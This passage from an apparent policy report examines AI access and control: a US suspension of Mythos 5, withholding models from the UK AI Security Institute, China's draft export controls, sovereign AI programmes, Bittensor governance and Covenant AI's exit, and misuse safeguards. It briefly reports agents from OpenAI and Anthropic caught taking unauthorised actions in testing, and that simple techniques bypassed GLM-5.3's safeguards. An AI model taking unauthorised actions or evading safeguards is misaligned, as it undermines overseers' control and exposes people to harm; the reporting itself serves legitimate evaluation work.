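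Similar cut-offs happened before the dispute over Fable 5. *Fable 5 & Mythos 5*, by the French government's advisory council on AI (the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique), cites Adobe's suspension of its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an American executive order. It also cites Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court who has lost access to American digital services because of US sanctions. He could not solve this by switching to another American company. The council nevertheless thinks large or lasting cut-offs of ordinary services such as office software are unlikely.

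Foreign users could protect themselves by using a provider outside American jurisdiction or by running an open-weight model on computers they control. Neither would have fully replaced Mythos 5 for finding security flaws. Decentralised training would have helped only if it had already produced a model good enough to use. Keeping data with its owners would not have restored access to a model held by Anthropic. Better identity checks would have let Americans keep their access, but would not have helped the foreign users whom the order targeted.

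### The dispute over British testing

Access can also matter to people who test models for the public. In September 2026, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK's AI Security Institute until American authorities had reviewed them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that, according to an official, the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners.

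The institute had already missed one important model. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* reports that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without first giving it to the institute. Anthropic said only that the model was available to a set of American organisations. The institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

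The American request has a reasonable purpose, since a model that can find flaws in government systems is itself sensitive, and a review might let the United States repair those flaws first. But a delay could leave only one government's testers able to warn the public before release. The British institute had found problems worth knowing about. In April, it reported that an earlier Mythos model was the first to complete the institute's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In August, its testers caught OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unauthorised actions.

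Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that British officials played down the effect of the request and stressed that the two governments were still working together. However, the institute depends on the companies' voluntary cooperation. A binding agreement between several countries to share test results would make it harder for one government to exclude the others. The institute needs no permission to test open-weight models, but it can usually start only after they are public.

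### China's draft export controls

People who turn to Chinese open-weight models to avoid American restrictions face a similar risk from Beijing. In July 2026, Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. The options included barring public release, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank. In October the ministry published draft controls, which the centre's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* calls a sign of a potential shift in China's long support for open-weight models.

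The draft of 16 October would add 40 technologies to China's list of controlled exports. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), companies could not export 14 of them at all and would need a licence for the other 26. Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, lists the reported thresholds for large models: training compute of 10²⁶ FLOP, at least two trillion parameters (weights) and a place in the world's top ten on relevant rankings. The draft also covers models trained on important Chinese data.

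According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and open-source exports of controlled technology would go through a simplified licensing procedure. Existing models would thus remain free to use, but a developer might need permission to publish the weights of a powerful new one. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces.

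That last exception could change what foreigners receive. If Beijing refused a licence for a model's weights, users abroad could still use the model as a service on its developer's computers, but they would lose the protection of having their own copy.

Kimi K3.1 Pro illustrates how much depends on the final wording. Its 2.8 trillion weights put it above the size threshold, but it uses only about 104 billion of them for each token. To reach the compute threshold by the usual estimate, Moonshot would have had to train it on about

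10²⁶ / (6 × 1.04 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁴ tokens

That is 160 trillion, nearly nine times as many as Marin planned to use for its largest model. The estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, but K3.1 Pro probably used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The controls would therefore cover a similar new model if it had to exceed only one threshold, but probably not if it had to exceed all of them.

An interim rule in the announcement took effect at once. Until the final list is in force, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, including exports already under way. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the list with such a rule. Companies must register if they sell a technology abroad, license it to foreigners or transfer control of it to a foreign owner. It is less clear how the rule applies to a file that anyone can download. It did not stop the most important release since the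 announcement, Moonshot's publication of K3.1 Pro's weights 19 days later, on 4 November.

The consultation ended on 15 November. Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is making clear that it can close off the supply, but is not doing so now. That seems the best interpretation of the exemption and Moonshot's release.

Dependence on Chinese models is growing. Rogin and Frankel report in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* that these models handled nearly 60 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter by August 2026, almost three times their share in January. The US government was considering limits on American companies' use of Chinese open models. An American company that chose one as a backup could therefore lose access to new versions if the Chinese government restricted their release, or lose permission to use the model if the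 US government imposed limits.

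## Counts of national AI programmes and what they depend on

Governments that fear losing access to American or Chinese AI can fund some of their own. These efforts, known as sovereign AI, aim to give a state control over some of the models, data, computing or rules that its AI use depends on. If many states succeed, more governments will share control of AI worldwide, but each may also gain power over its own citizens.

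### What the main index includes

Most reported figures on sovereign AI come from an index by the think tank CNAS. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 government-backed projects in 67 countries and the European Union as of mid-2026. Governments launched 41 of these in the first half of 2026, down from 51 in the previous six months. The index excludes the United States and China.

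CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) includes a project only if it has documented government support, an explicit national aim and a real investment in computing, models or data. If the project's budget is public, the government must contribute at least $2 million for infrastructure or $250,000 for a model or dataset. The index excludes purchases of ordinary commercial AI services and laws that come without investment.

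A project can therefore be hundreds of times larger than another and still count once. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* lists a $4.2 million grant for shared computing at the University of Cape Town, which hopes to serve 300 users by the project's third year. It also lists Abu Dhabi's Sovereign AI Cloud, with a budget of $3.54 billion. That budget is a poor guide to computing power. The entry mentions just over 4,000 Nvidia chips, which would cost about $170 million at the price Epoch AI uses for similar chips, so most of the budget must be for other things. CNAS also warns that its investment totals mix announced plans with signed contracts and money already spent.

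The index has no field for how many people use a project or how well a model performs. A project can be listed as "operational" when it offers only part of its service, and as "announced" before it has gone to tender. Half of the 184 projects date from the year to June 2026, so it is too early to say how many will last.

Activity is also very uneven across countries. Forty per cent of the countries back only one project each. The ten largest spenders account for about 90 per cent of disclosed investment, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone account for nearly two-thirds.

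### Chips and data centres

About 59 per cent of the projects involve infrastructure, mostly data centres, supercomputers and schemes that give researchers or companies time on them. Among new projects in the first half of 2026, the share was 80 per cent. In a narrower count, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the number of state-backed AI supercomputing clusters in Europe and Central Asia rose from 3 in 2018 to 44 in 2025.

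Nearly all sovereign language models depend on one American company, Nvidia. Han's *NVIDIA Dominates the Sovereign AI Infrastructure Market as Well* (2026) reports that the market research firm Counterpoint counted about 170 such models in 55 countries, and that 92.4 per cent of them used Nvidia's chips. Two other American companies, AMD and Cerebras, had 4.1 and 1.7 per cent. Han says the models were both trained and run on Nvidia's chips, but udn's *AI自主抗衡大國／多國布局主權AI 防美中牽制* mentions only training, so the safest reading is that the models used Nvidia's chips at some stage.

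CNAS found Nvidia's chips in 45 per cent of infrastructure projects. That is probably a minimum, because some entries, including Cape Town's, do not name a chip supplier.

If the United States banned chip exports to a country, chips already in a state-owned data centre would keep working, but the country could not easily replace them or add more. A country that relies on a cloud run by a foreign company is more immediately exposed, because the company could stop the service.

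### Models, data and rules

Only some national models are national from the start. CNAS counted 21 projects that train a model from scratch, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024. About two-thirds of these models have fewer than 70 billion weights. One of the larger ones is South Korea's A.X K1, which has 519 billion weights but uses 33 billion for each token. A consortium led by SK Telecom trained it on about 10 trillion tokens, which by the usual estimate took

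6 × 3.3 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹³ ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is four times the compute of Covenant-72B, from a cluster of at most 1,536 chips. It is about one-fiftieth of 10²⁶ FLOP, a level most Claude models of 2026 were below.

A weaker model can still be useful. Switzerland trained Apertus from scratch, and the canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents. CNAS reports that the adapted model does this better than Meta's Llama Scout. The canton's officials accepted less general ability in exchange for a model they can keep under Swiss control.

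Most other programmes adapt open weights from abroad. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) analysed the January version of the index, in which 40 of 50 model projects disclosed how they built their models. Seventeen trained from scratch, 19 adapted an existing model and 4 did both, so 23 of the 40 relied on someone else's weights. By June, CNAS had identified the base model of 25 of about 63 projects, and 14 of those 25 used Llama. The true number of adaptations is probably higher, since many projects do not disclose a base model.

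The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures how concentrated these dependencies are, with a monopoly scoring 10,000. The first row uses the 36 base models that Chavez counted across the 23 projects, and the second uses Counterpoint's shares.

| What national models depend on | Concentration by company | Concentration by company's home country |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | 2,400 | 4,700 |
| Chips | 8,600 | at least 9,600 |

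The programmes' base models come from a fairly varied set of companies, but Meta, Google and OpenAI, all American, together supplied 23 of the 36. One American policy on open weights could therefore affect most programmes' next upgrade. Meta and Alibaba might also stop releasing open models without any government ordering them to. Chavez notes that Meta judged its newer Muse Spark unsuitable for open release, and that Alibaba was signalling a more closed approach to Qwen.

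Data projects make up just 9 per cent of all projects and 5 per cent of those new in 2026. This is surprising, because local data is one of the few advantages a small country has over a large AI company.

These inventories barely cover legal rules, which can undo the benefit of local hosting. Chatham House, a London think tank, cites the US CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets American authorities make US-based companies hand over data. The National reports that in some circumstances this includes data stored in Europe.

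### France: backing a model developer

France supports Mistral, a Paris company that trains its own models and publishes the weights of many of them, so customers can run those models on their own machines. Chavez found Mistral's models in six national projects, including Danish, Bulgarian and Polish ones.

Mistral's customers would therefore have kept their models through the June 2026 suspension. The company is less well protected against a loss of chips or capital. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes its growing reliance on Nvidia for hardware and on Microsoft for finance and customers. In September 2026 Mistral raised €3 billion (about $3.5 billion) in a round led by Samsung, according to its *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) projects that a leading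 computing cluster will cost $5.7 billion in 2026 and $20.6 billion in 2028, so even a record sum for Mistral would not buy one.

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, also makes an economic case. He estimates that within five to ten years the EU could spend about €1 trillion a year on AI output, most of which would go to American cloud companies if nothing changed. He has an obvious interest in that forecast. A European provider would keep more of the money in Europe, except for whatever it paid to Nvidia.

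### Singapore: adapting open models

The national programme AI Singapore develops SEA-LION, a family of open models for South-East Asian languages, and has built versions on models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. Adapting a model costs far less than training one from scratch, and it most benefits people whose languages the original developers neglected. Because the SEA-LION models are open, developers in Indonesia or Thailand can use them without joining a Singaporean service.

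This approach withstands the loss of any one supplier better than the French one does, because AI Singapore can switch to another base model, though developers have to repeat the training and tests on it. If American and Chinese companies all stopped publishing strong models, SEA-LION would keep working but fall steadily further behind.

India adapts existing models, trains others from scratch and subsidises computing. It has 11 projects, more than any other country, and is one of the few with working programmes for computing, models and data. If it lost access to foreign models, it would still have engineers who have built their own, which a country that only adapts models might lack.

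### The Gulf: hosting foreign technology

The Gulf states have spent most heavily on data centres. Saudi Arabia's state-owned company Humain is building them with Nvidia, and the Emirati company G42 is working with OpenAI and Nvidia on the Stargate UAE project. The government owns the Abu Dhabi cloud, Oracle operates it, and Nvidia supplies the chips. Its main users are government bodies and regulated industries, so it does less for the general public than an open model does.

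Local computing protects these users if a cable breaks or a data centre abroad fails, but it offers little protection against an American order that Oracle would have to obey. It can also add a risk, as the drone strikes on Amazon's Emirati data centres showed. The UAE has reduced its dependence on American models by using Alibaba's Qwen as the base for K2-Think, a reasoning model with open weights. But this means relying on China for the base model and on the United States for most of the chips, and either country could interrupt the next version.

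Gulf governments have some leverage because American companies want their money and energy. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, cautions that a country may be able to use such leverage only once before its suppliers find alternatives.

### Britain's review of losing access

In August 2026, the British government asked officials to estimate what the economy would lose without new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Fakti's *UK Urgently Assesses Economic Impact of Potential Loss of Access*. The government expected an answer within weeks but has not published one. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the National Cyber Security Centre, took some comfort from the June suspension, because Anthropic could not exclude foreigners without also cutting off Americans. That deterrent to excluding foreigners would disappear if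 Anthropic could reliably check users' nationality.

Public advice to the British government has mostly favoured combining foreign and domestic AI. The Council for Science and Technology, the government's senior scientific advisers, wants Britain to keep its access to the most advanced systems and explore a publicly governed British model for researchers, start-ups and public services, according to Cyprus Mail's *UK urged to build domestic tech capabilities or lose AI sovereignty* (2026). Researchers at the University of Surrey recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access from each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. A guarantee from Washington would be worth more if Britain had something to withhold in return, but IPPR's *Public sector worryingly dependent on US tech* finds that British strengths such as chip design offer little leverage. It proposes an alliance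 of middle powers, meaning well-resourced countries other than the United States and China.

IPPR also shows that a count can easily overstate independence. The public sector spent £19.2 billion with its 150 largest technology suppliers, and 42 per cent of that went to companies with British headquarters. The share fell to 15 per cent when IPPR excluded resellers of foreign products and companies with foreign owners or largely foreign staff.

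### The case for pooling

Abecassis and colleagues argue for a shared laboratory on the grounds that training a model costs the same however many countries use it. They project that a leading training run will cost $2.8 billion in 2027, so ten countries sharing one would pay $280 million each instead of $2.8 billion each. Research and data centres would cost much more than the run, but members could share those costs too. The cost of running a model grows with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own use.

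Their evidence that such a laboratory could reach the frontier is weaker. In the sample of AI supercomputers they use, the G7 countries other than the United States have a combined 79,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States. They also note that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China, but that figure includes people who left long ago for American companies and may not want to return.

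Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, estimates that a serious attempt would cost roughly $500 billion over four years and use about 3 million advanced chips. In July 2026, the EU opened a tender for up to seven large AI data centres, with at most €10 billion of public money and a hoped-for €20 billion from investors. Together that is about $35 billion, or 7 per cent of Leicht's estimate. Leicht admits that some readers will take the plan as proof that it could never work.

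Money is one obstacle, and US pressure could be another. Washington could offer one member new data centres and an exemption from export controls if it left, so Leicht wants members to commit most of their resources in a form they cannot take back. Brookings describes a draft letter in which the US State Department warns partners in an American supply-chain pact against "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with its own. It is unclear whether the department sent the letter.

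A cheaper proposal, "Airbus for AI", is named after the aircraft maker that European governments created to compete with Boeing. As Taipei Times (2025) describes it, a public-private laboratory would train base models and give them away for others to build on. Each member could keep a copy, so members would not have to trust each other for continued access. But countries outside the project would also get the models for free, which weakens the incentive to pay.

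Pooling already works on a small scale for inference. According to Dhaka Courier, a coalition of laboratories and cloud companies offers free access to Apertus, and a user's request may go to Amazon in Switzerland, Exoscale in Austria, Cudo Compute in Norway or public computing centres in Switzerland and Australia. If an American order forced Amazon out, the others could continue, provided they had capacity for its traffic. Sharing inference is much easier to organise than joint training because each host needs only a copy of the same model file.

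### Duplicated effort and state power

National AI programmes often duplicate each other's spending. Brookings criticises European governments for competing over whose company will lead and where the data centres will go. The Tony Blair Institute's *Open source AI critical for middle powers' global standing* calls national frontier models a distraction for most governments, because such models would probably fall behind within months, and recommends using open models instead.

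Adapting open models is a good approach for as long as others publish strong ones. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to block the release of the most capable open models eventually, and countries without their own developers would then have nothing new to adapt. Some duplication between national programmes is worth funding in case this happens. But if ten national models all need Nvidia's next chip, a delay to that chip would delay all of them. A government that wants resilience may therefore gain more from a second type of chip, or a tested agreement to use a neighbour's computers, than from another national model.

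The other objection is that moving control from a foreign company to a national government makes a country more independent but may not give its citizens any more say. A ministry with its own chips, model and records can monitor its critics without anyone's consent, whereas a foreign provider could refuse to help. *AI-Enabled Coups* raises a similar concern, that rulers will no longer need officials who might refuse an order.

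Chavez found that 43 of the 50 national model projects had released their weights or promised to, and only three were clearly closed, including Oman's Moein, which is for internal government use. Open weights let companies, universities and opponents of the government run and examine the same model as the government, but they do not give anyone a share of the state's data centres or reveal how officials use the model. CNAS records who may use each project, but not whether people can challenge decisions that officials make with it.

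## Studies of who controls shared AI projects

Moving control of AI from a foreign company to a national government still leaves one body in charge. Some projects try to share decisions more widely by involving token holders, a sample of the public or an independent trust. In the best-documented cases, many people can take part, but a small group can change the rules.

### How Bittensor pays for AI work

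Bittensor, the blockchain network on which Covenant AI trained Covenant-72B, pays people for AI work in newly created tokens called TAO. A blockchain is a ledger that several computers store and update together. The work takes place in subnets, which are separate markets for tasks such as answering prompts, generating images or training a model. In *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets*, Maymin (2026) counted 128 subnets in March 2026. Maymin co-owns a project on the network.

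Each subnet has people in four roles:

- Miners do the work. The peers who trained Covenant-72B were miners.
- Validators score the miners. A validator's influence depends on its stake, the amount of TAO locked up behind it.
- Delegators add their own TAO to a validator's stake and receive part of its income.
- The subnet's owner sets the task and the rules for scoring it.

Miners receive 41 per cent of a subnet's rewards, validators and their delegators another 41 per cent, and the owner 18 per cent. In March 2026 the network paid out about $1.2 million a day. An equal split would have given each subnet about $9,400 a day, but Maymin found that rewards differed between subnets by a factor of 77.

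Stake matters because the network limits each miner's score to the highest level that validators with at least half the stake support. Suppose three validators hold 40, 35 and 25 per cent of the stake and give a miner scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. Validators with 60 per cent of the stake gave at least 0.3, so the network reduces the 0.9 to 0.3. The miner's total is

(0.40 × 0.2) + (0.35 × 0.3) + (0.25 × 0.3) = 0.26

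Without the limit, it would be 0.41. The rule stops a validator with a small stake from greatly overpaying a friend. But if the generous validator held 55 per cent of the stake, its score of 0.9 would count in full, whatever scores the others gave the miner.

### How concentrated stake is

Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, measured how many wallets (accounts that hold tokens) it would take to reach such a majority. They collected 6.7 million daily records from March 2023 to February 2025, covering 121,567 wallets in all 64 subnets that then existed. Of these, 106,839 had mined and 37,642 had validated, so at least 22,914 had done both in different subnets.

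| Measure | Stake | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the richest 1 per cent of wallets, median subnet | 90 per cent | 24 per cent |
| Range of that share | 38 to almost 100 per cent | 12 to 57 per cent |
| Gini coefficient, average | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| Herfindahl-Hirschman index, average (monopoly = 10,000) | 1,377 | 623 |

In more than half of the subnets, under 1 per cent of wallets held a majority of the stake. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 1,377 indicates less concentration, since a market with about seven equal holders would have a similar score. The Gini coefficient is higher because it also reflects the many wallets that hold almost nothing.

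Some of those wallets had probably left long before. The largest subnets in the data had 10,000 to 20,000 wallets each, but Maymin says at most 256 can take part at once. If the same limit applied earlier, counting wallets that had already left may have exaggerated the inequality. The main finding still holds in Lui and Sun's daily snapshots, where it typically took 1 to 2 per cent of wallets to form a majority, or three to five wallets in a full subnet.

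Lui and Sun compare this with a 51 per cent attack on Bitcoin, in which someone with most of the network's computing power can block or reverse payments. The comparison overstates what stake can do because, according to Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing*, the Rao Foundation runs the computers that add entries to Bittensor's ledger. A few large stakeholders could decide which miners in a subnet get paid, but they could not rewrite the ledger.

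Stake also predicted income better than performance did. Miners' rewards had a correlation of 0.5 to 0.8 with their stake, but only 0.1 to 0.3 with validators' trust in them. Stake may not have caused all of the higher income, because miners can add their earnings to their stake. The trust score measures agreement among validators, which is not the same as the quality of a miner's work.

The study has other limits. One person may own several wallets, which would make control look more dispersed than it is. A validator may hold stake for thousands of delegators who could move it elsewhere, and Lui and Sun did not study how delegators do this. Lui and Sun both work for FLock.io, which develops its own decentralised AI platform.

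The data also ends one day before a major reform. Until February 2025, the 64 largest validators decided how much each subnet received. Since then each subnet has had its own token, and TAO holders direct rewards to a subnet by buying that token. *State of Bittensor* (Gaspar, 2026) reports that holders had put only about 21 per cent of all TAO into subnets by May 2026, and that the 20 largest holders drove most of a week's trading in over a third of subnets. A few large traders can therefore still move the market on which rewards now depend.

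Lui and Sun propose capping the stake counted for each wallet at the 88th percentile. In their simulation, a majority then required about 20 per cent of wallets. But a rich holder could avoid the cap by dividing tokens among several wallets, so the cap would work only if the network could identify the wallets' owners.

### Who can change the software

TAO holders do not control the network's software, and distributing TAO equally would not change that. According to Bittensor's *Governance* (2026), the Opentensor Foundation's three keys control upgrades, and there is no voting on the blockchain. A "Senate" of large stakeholders used to vote, but developers have removed it from the software. Blockworks adds that any two of the three keys are enough to approve an upgrade, and that the keys are held by foundation employees whose names the foundation has not published.

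Counted by keys, the smallest controlling coalition is two people, but it is one organisation if their employer can instruct them. In Szeląg and colleagues' terms, upgrades have three points of control but only one centre when employment is the anchor. This arrangement protects much better against the theft of a single key than against misuse by the foundation.

Bittensor's other functions are more dispersed. Anyone can mine or start a subnet without showing identification, separate teams run the subnets, and the code is open source. TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Roadmap to a 1,000-Year Intelligence Federation* summarises a June 2026 essay in which Steeves, one of the network's two founders, relies on these facts. He also concedes that he and a small group of trusted engineers decide the network's core direction. He thinks AI moves too fast for democratic decisions and that decentralising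 too early would lock in mediocrity.

The developers have designed a voting system but had not put it into use by the summer of 2026. Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026) sets out these steps:

1. One of at most 20 appointed proposers submits a change.
2. The three key holders have seven days to consider it, and two of them must agree.
3. Up to 32 reviewers, chosen from the largest stakeholders and the owners of the most valuable subnets, can then cancel it by a majority or speed it up with 75 per cent support.
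4. If they do neither, the change takes effect after one to two days.

This would let people outside the foundation veto changes, but not pass one that the key holders oppose. An earlier draft in Bittensor's developer documentation would have let each of the two groups of reviewers replace one key holder every six months. Under the August plan, adding or removing a key holder would follow the same process as any other change, so two of the three key holders would have to approve a replacement.

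The target date for full decentralisation has also moved. Gaspar reports that a February roadmap set it for the end of 2026. By June, according to Blockworks, Steeves was aiming for about December 2027.

### Covenant AI's departure

Covenant AI left Bittensor on 9 April 2026, less than a month after Covenant-72B drew wide attention. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, accused Steeves of keeping effective control of the three keys and making changes without any process. Dare also said Steeves had suspended rewards to Covenant AI's subnets, removed its power to moderate its own channels and sold tokens to put pressure on it.

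Steeves denied most of this the next day. In The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026), he said that he has no power to suspend rewards and that he sold some of his tokens because the subnets were not running. He did not answer the claim about the keys.

| Subject | Documented or admitted | In dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrades | Two of three foundation employees can approve one without a vote | Whether Steeves controls those employees |
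| Rewards | Steeves sold tokens in Covenant AI's subnets | Whether he also used a special power to cut their rewards |
| Moderation | Steeves temporarily stopped Dare from deleting posts | Whether he was silencing Covenant AI or protecting its critics |
| Motives | Dare sold tokens worth about $10 million within hours of the announcement | Whether Steeves sold tokens as a punishment, and whether Dare left on principle or for profit |

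Both accounts of the rewards could be partly true. Since November 2025, a subnet's share of rewards has depended on how much TAO flows into and out of it. A large investor can therefore reduce a subnet's income by selling its token, without any special access. Steeves said his sales came to less than 1 per cent of what he had invested in Dare's teams. The owner of another subnet put them at about 5 per cent of his holdings, according to TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism*.

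Steeves's denial does not settle who controls the keys, so Gaspar is too generous in writing that Steeves dispelled many of the allegations. Gaspar also discloses that he will benefit if interest in Bittensor grows. Steeves later admitted that he sets the core direction, which supports Dare's general complaint but does not show that Steeves can command the key holders. He had stepped down in February 2026 as head of the foundation that employs them.

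Ordinary investors had no say in any of this. The price of TAO fell 15 per cent within two hours of the announcement, and tokens in Covenant AI's subnets lost up to 40 per cent almost immediately. Steeves promised new rules to discourage subnet owners from selling suddenly. xTAO (2026), a company that runs a validator, reports that owners could lock up their stake from May, and that the foundation doubled the number of available subnets to 256 that month.

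### Public input on model behaviour

AI companies have also asked members of the public how models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. They recruited about 1,000 American adults who were broadly representative in age, gender, income and region. Participants used an online platform to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

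Anthropic's researchers removed statements they considered irrelevant, duplicated or impractical, and turned widely supported ones into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. About half of this public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own, but it put more emphasis on objectivity and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities.

The researchers then trained one small model on each list. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in tests, and the two were about equally good at language and mathematics.

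The project had much less effect on Anthropic's products. When the company released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights. Anthropic had chosen the question, filtered the answers and decided what to adopt. The project also left out the hardest choices because it looked for consensus. Participants disagreed, for instance, about whether AI should put the common good ahead of individual liberty, so neither position entered the public constitution, and Anthropic still decided such questions itself.

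OpenAI's collective alignment project, published in August 2025, asked more than 1,000 people from several countries to rank answers to sensitive questions and explain their choices. OpenAI compared the rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and found that participants mostly agreed with it. Where they disagreed, staff drafted changes, then adopted some and rejected or postponed others. The immediate result was a revised document, which is weaker evidence of a change in model behaviour than Anthropic's comparison of two trained models.

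A sample of 1,000 people costs little and can reveal widely held views that a company's staff have missed. But the participants in both projects were advisers who could not put a question on the agenda, block a release or insist on a second vote if the company ignored them. Giving them that power would require a binding commitment, such as a rule that the company must either adopt a proposal with 75 per cent support or put its refusal to an independent board.

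### Company control as a comparison

Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public describes openly concentrated control. According to Fortune's report that month, a trust elects most of the board, and its trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock. The seven co-founders hold, through a joint company, a single special share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else.

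Each founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, and the founders could keep that majority after doing so. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the joint company for 90 days. The trust's right to elect directors has no end date but can be amended, so the trust's independence depends partly on who can amend that right.

Anthropic's founders cannot use their special share to choose most of the directors, which is an important check on their control. Bittensor's token holders have no comparable check on the foundation that holds the keys. Anthropic's filing also states who has power and what would end it, whereas the people who can upgrade Bittensor are anonymous. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic therefore had the clearer formal limits on its leaders, although it does not brand itself as decentralised. Bittensor was still far more open to anyone who wanted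 to contribute or copy the code.

### Speaking, deciding and leaving

These arrangements offer three rights. A right to speak lets people tell those in charge what they want. A right to decide lets them approve or block something even if those in charge disagree. A right to leave with a working copy of the model or software lets them carry on separately.

| Group | Can decide | Can leave with a working copy |
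|---|---|---|
| Bittensor's token holders | Where rewards go, but not upgrades | The open-source code |
| Covenant-72B's peers | Whether to contribute | The complete model |
| Pluralis-8B's contributors | Whether to contribute | No, only fragments of the model |
| Participants in the Anthropic and OpenAI projects | Nothing binding | No |
| Anthropic's public shareholders | Almost nothing while the founders' share exists | No, though they can sell their shares |
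| Anthropic's trust | Who fills most seats on the board | No |

Everyone in the table can speak, but this is the weakest right because it works only when someone chooses to listen. A right to decide is stronger, but people can lose it if a majority turns against them or the rules change. People who have a copy of a model's weights can keep it without anyone's continued agreement. The copy also gives them bargaining power while they stay in the project, because leaders have more reason to satisfy contributors who could leave.

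Covenant AI's exit from Bittensor tested this right for both sides. The company could continue its research elsewhere because it had the model, the code and its staff. Bittensor could also continue because the code was public. TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking* reports that Steeves had rebuilt Covenant AI's main subnet within four days, using a new training method that gives all the rewards to the best model. The rebuilt subnet started with a model of about 1 billion weights, far smaller than Covenant-72B.

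Neither side could take everything. Gaspar points out that a departing team may struggle to bring its miners along, since many are anonymous. Dare still held the owner's key to the old subnet, and Steeves told people not to buy its token until this was resolved, because Dare might be able to drain the money. Code and weights are easy to copy, but a community, funds and chips stay with whoever controls them.

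The right to leave is also worth little to a volunteer who has a copy of Covenant-72B but no hardware that can run it.

### How shared projects handle urgent changes

A theft in July 2024 gives some support to Steeves's argument that votes are too slow. A malicious software package let an attacker steal about $8 million from Bittensor wallets. According to The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem*, the attack began at 19:06, the foundation noticed unusual transfers at 19:26, and it had stopped all transactions by 19:41. The foundation could act within 15 minutes of noticing because it did not need anyone's permission.

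Ethereum's developers could not simply order a change, so the response took much longer after an attacker drained an investment fund called The DAO in June 2016. About five weeks later, users adopted a new version of the software that returned the money. The delay was tolerable largely because the fund's rules prevented the attacker from withdrawing the money straight away. People who objected to the reversal used their right to leave with a copy and kept running the old version, now called Ethereum Classic.

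Dispersed projects can move quickly. When incompatible versions of Bitcoin's software split its ledger in March 2013, developers persuaded the operators of large mining pools to return to the older version, and the split ended within hours. But this worked partly because a few pools had so much of the computing power. Thousands of equal miners would have been harder to coordinate.

Bittensor's planned system would let a change take effect with the next block, normally within seconds, once two key holders and 24 of 32 reviewers approve it. Voting could take minutes if everyone were awake and agreed, but without enough reviewers the change would wait at least a day. Bittensor also plans to replace the foundation's computers with independently elected ones, after which the foundation could no longer halt transactions on its own.

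A project can avoid much of this conflict by separating the power to pause from the power to change the rules. A small emergency team could stop a service for, say, 48 hours, while any permanent change would need wider approval. The team could still cause harm, since even a justified pause cuts off every user, as Bittensor's halt did in 2024. But if the pause expired automatically and only a wider vote could renew it, the team could not use one emergency to take lasting control. Members would also need to rehearse the procedure so that people are available to vote in an emergency.

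## Evidence on misuse, safeguards and the power to stop a system

An emergency team can pause an AI service only if it controls the computers that run the service. The provider of a closed model controls these computers, so it can monitor how people use the model, ban an account, strengthen a safeguard for every user at once or withdraw the model. AISI points out that a developer who publishes a model's weights permanently gives up these powers over every downloaded copy. Users can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards by training it further.

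Much of a closed model's protection comes from separate programs on the provider's computers that screen requests and answers. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared Anthropic's safeguards with those of GLM-5.3, Z.ai's open-weight model. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic benefits from this comparison because it sells closed models, but the security firm Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks the firm set, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

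Central safeguards fail too, as Amazon's researchers showed with Fable 5, but the provider can repair them.

### The marginal-risk framework

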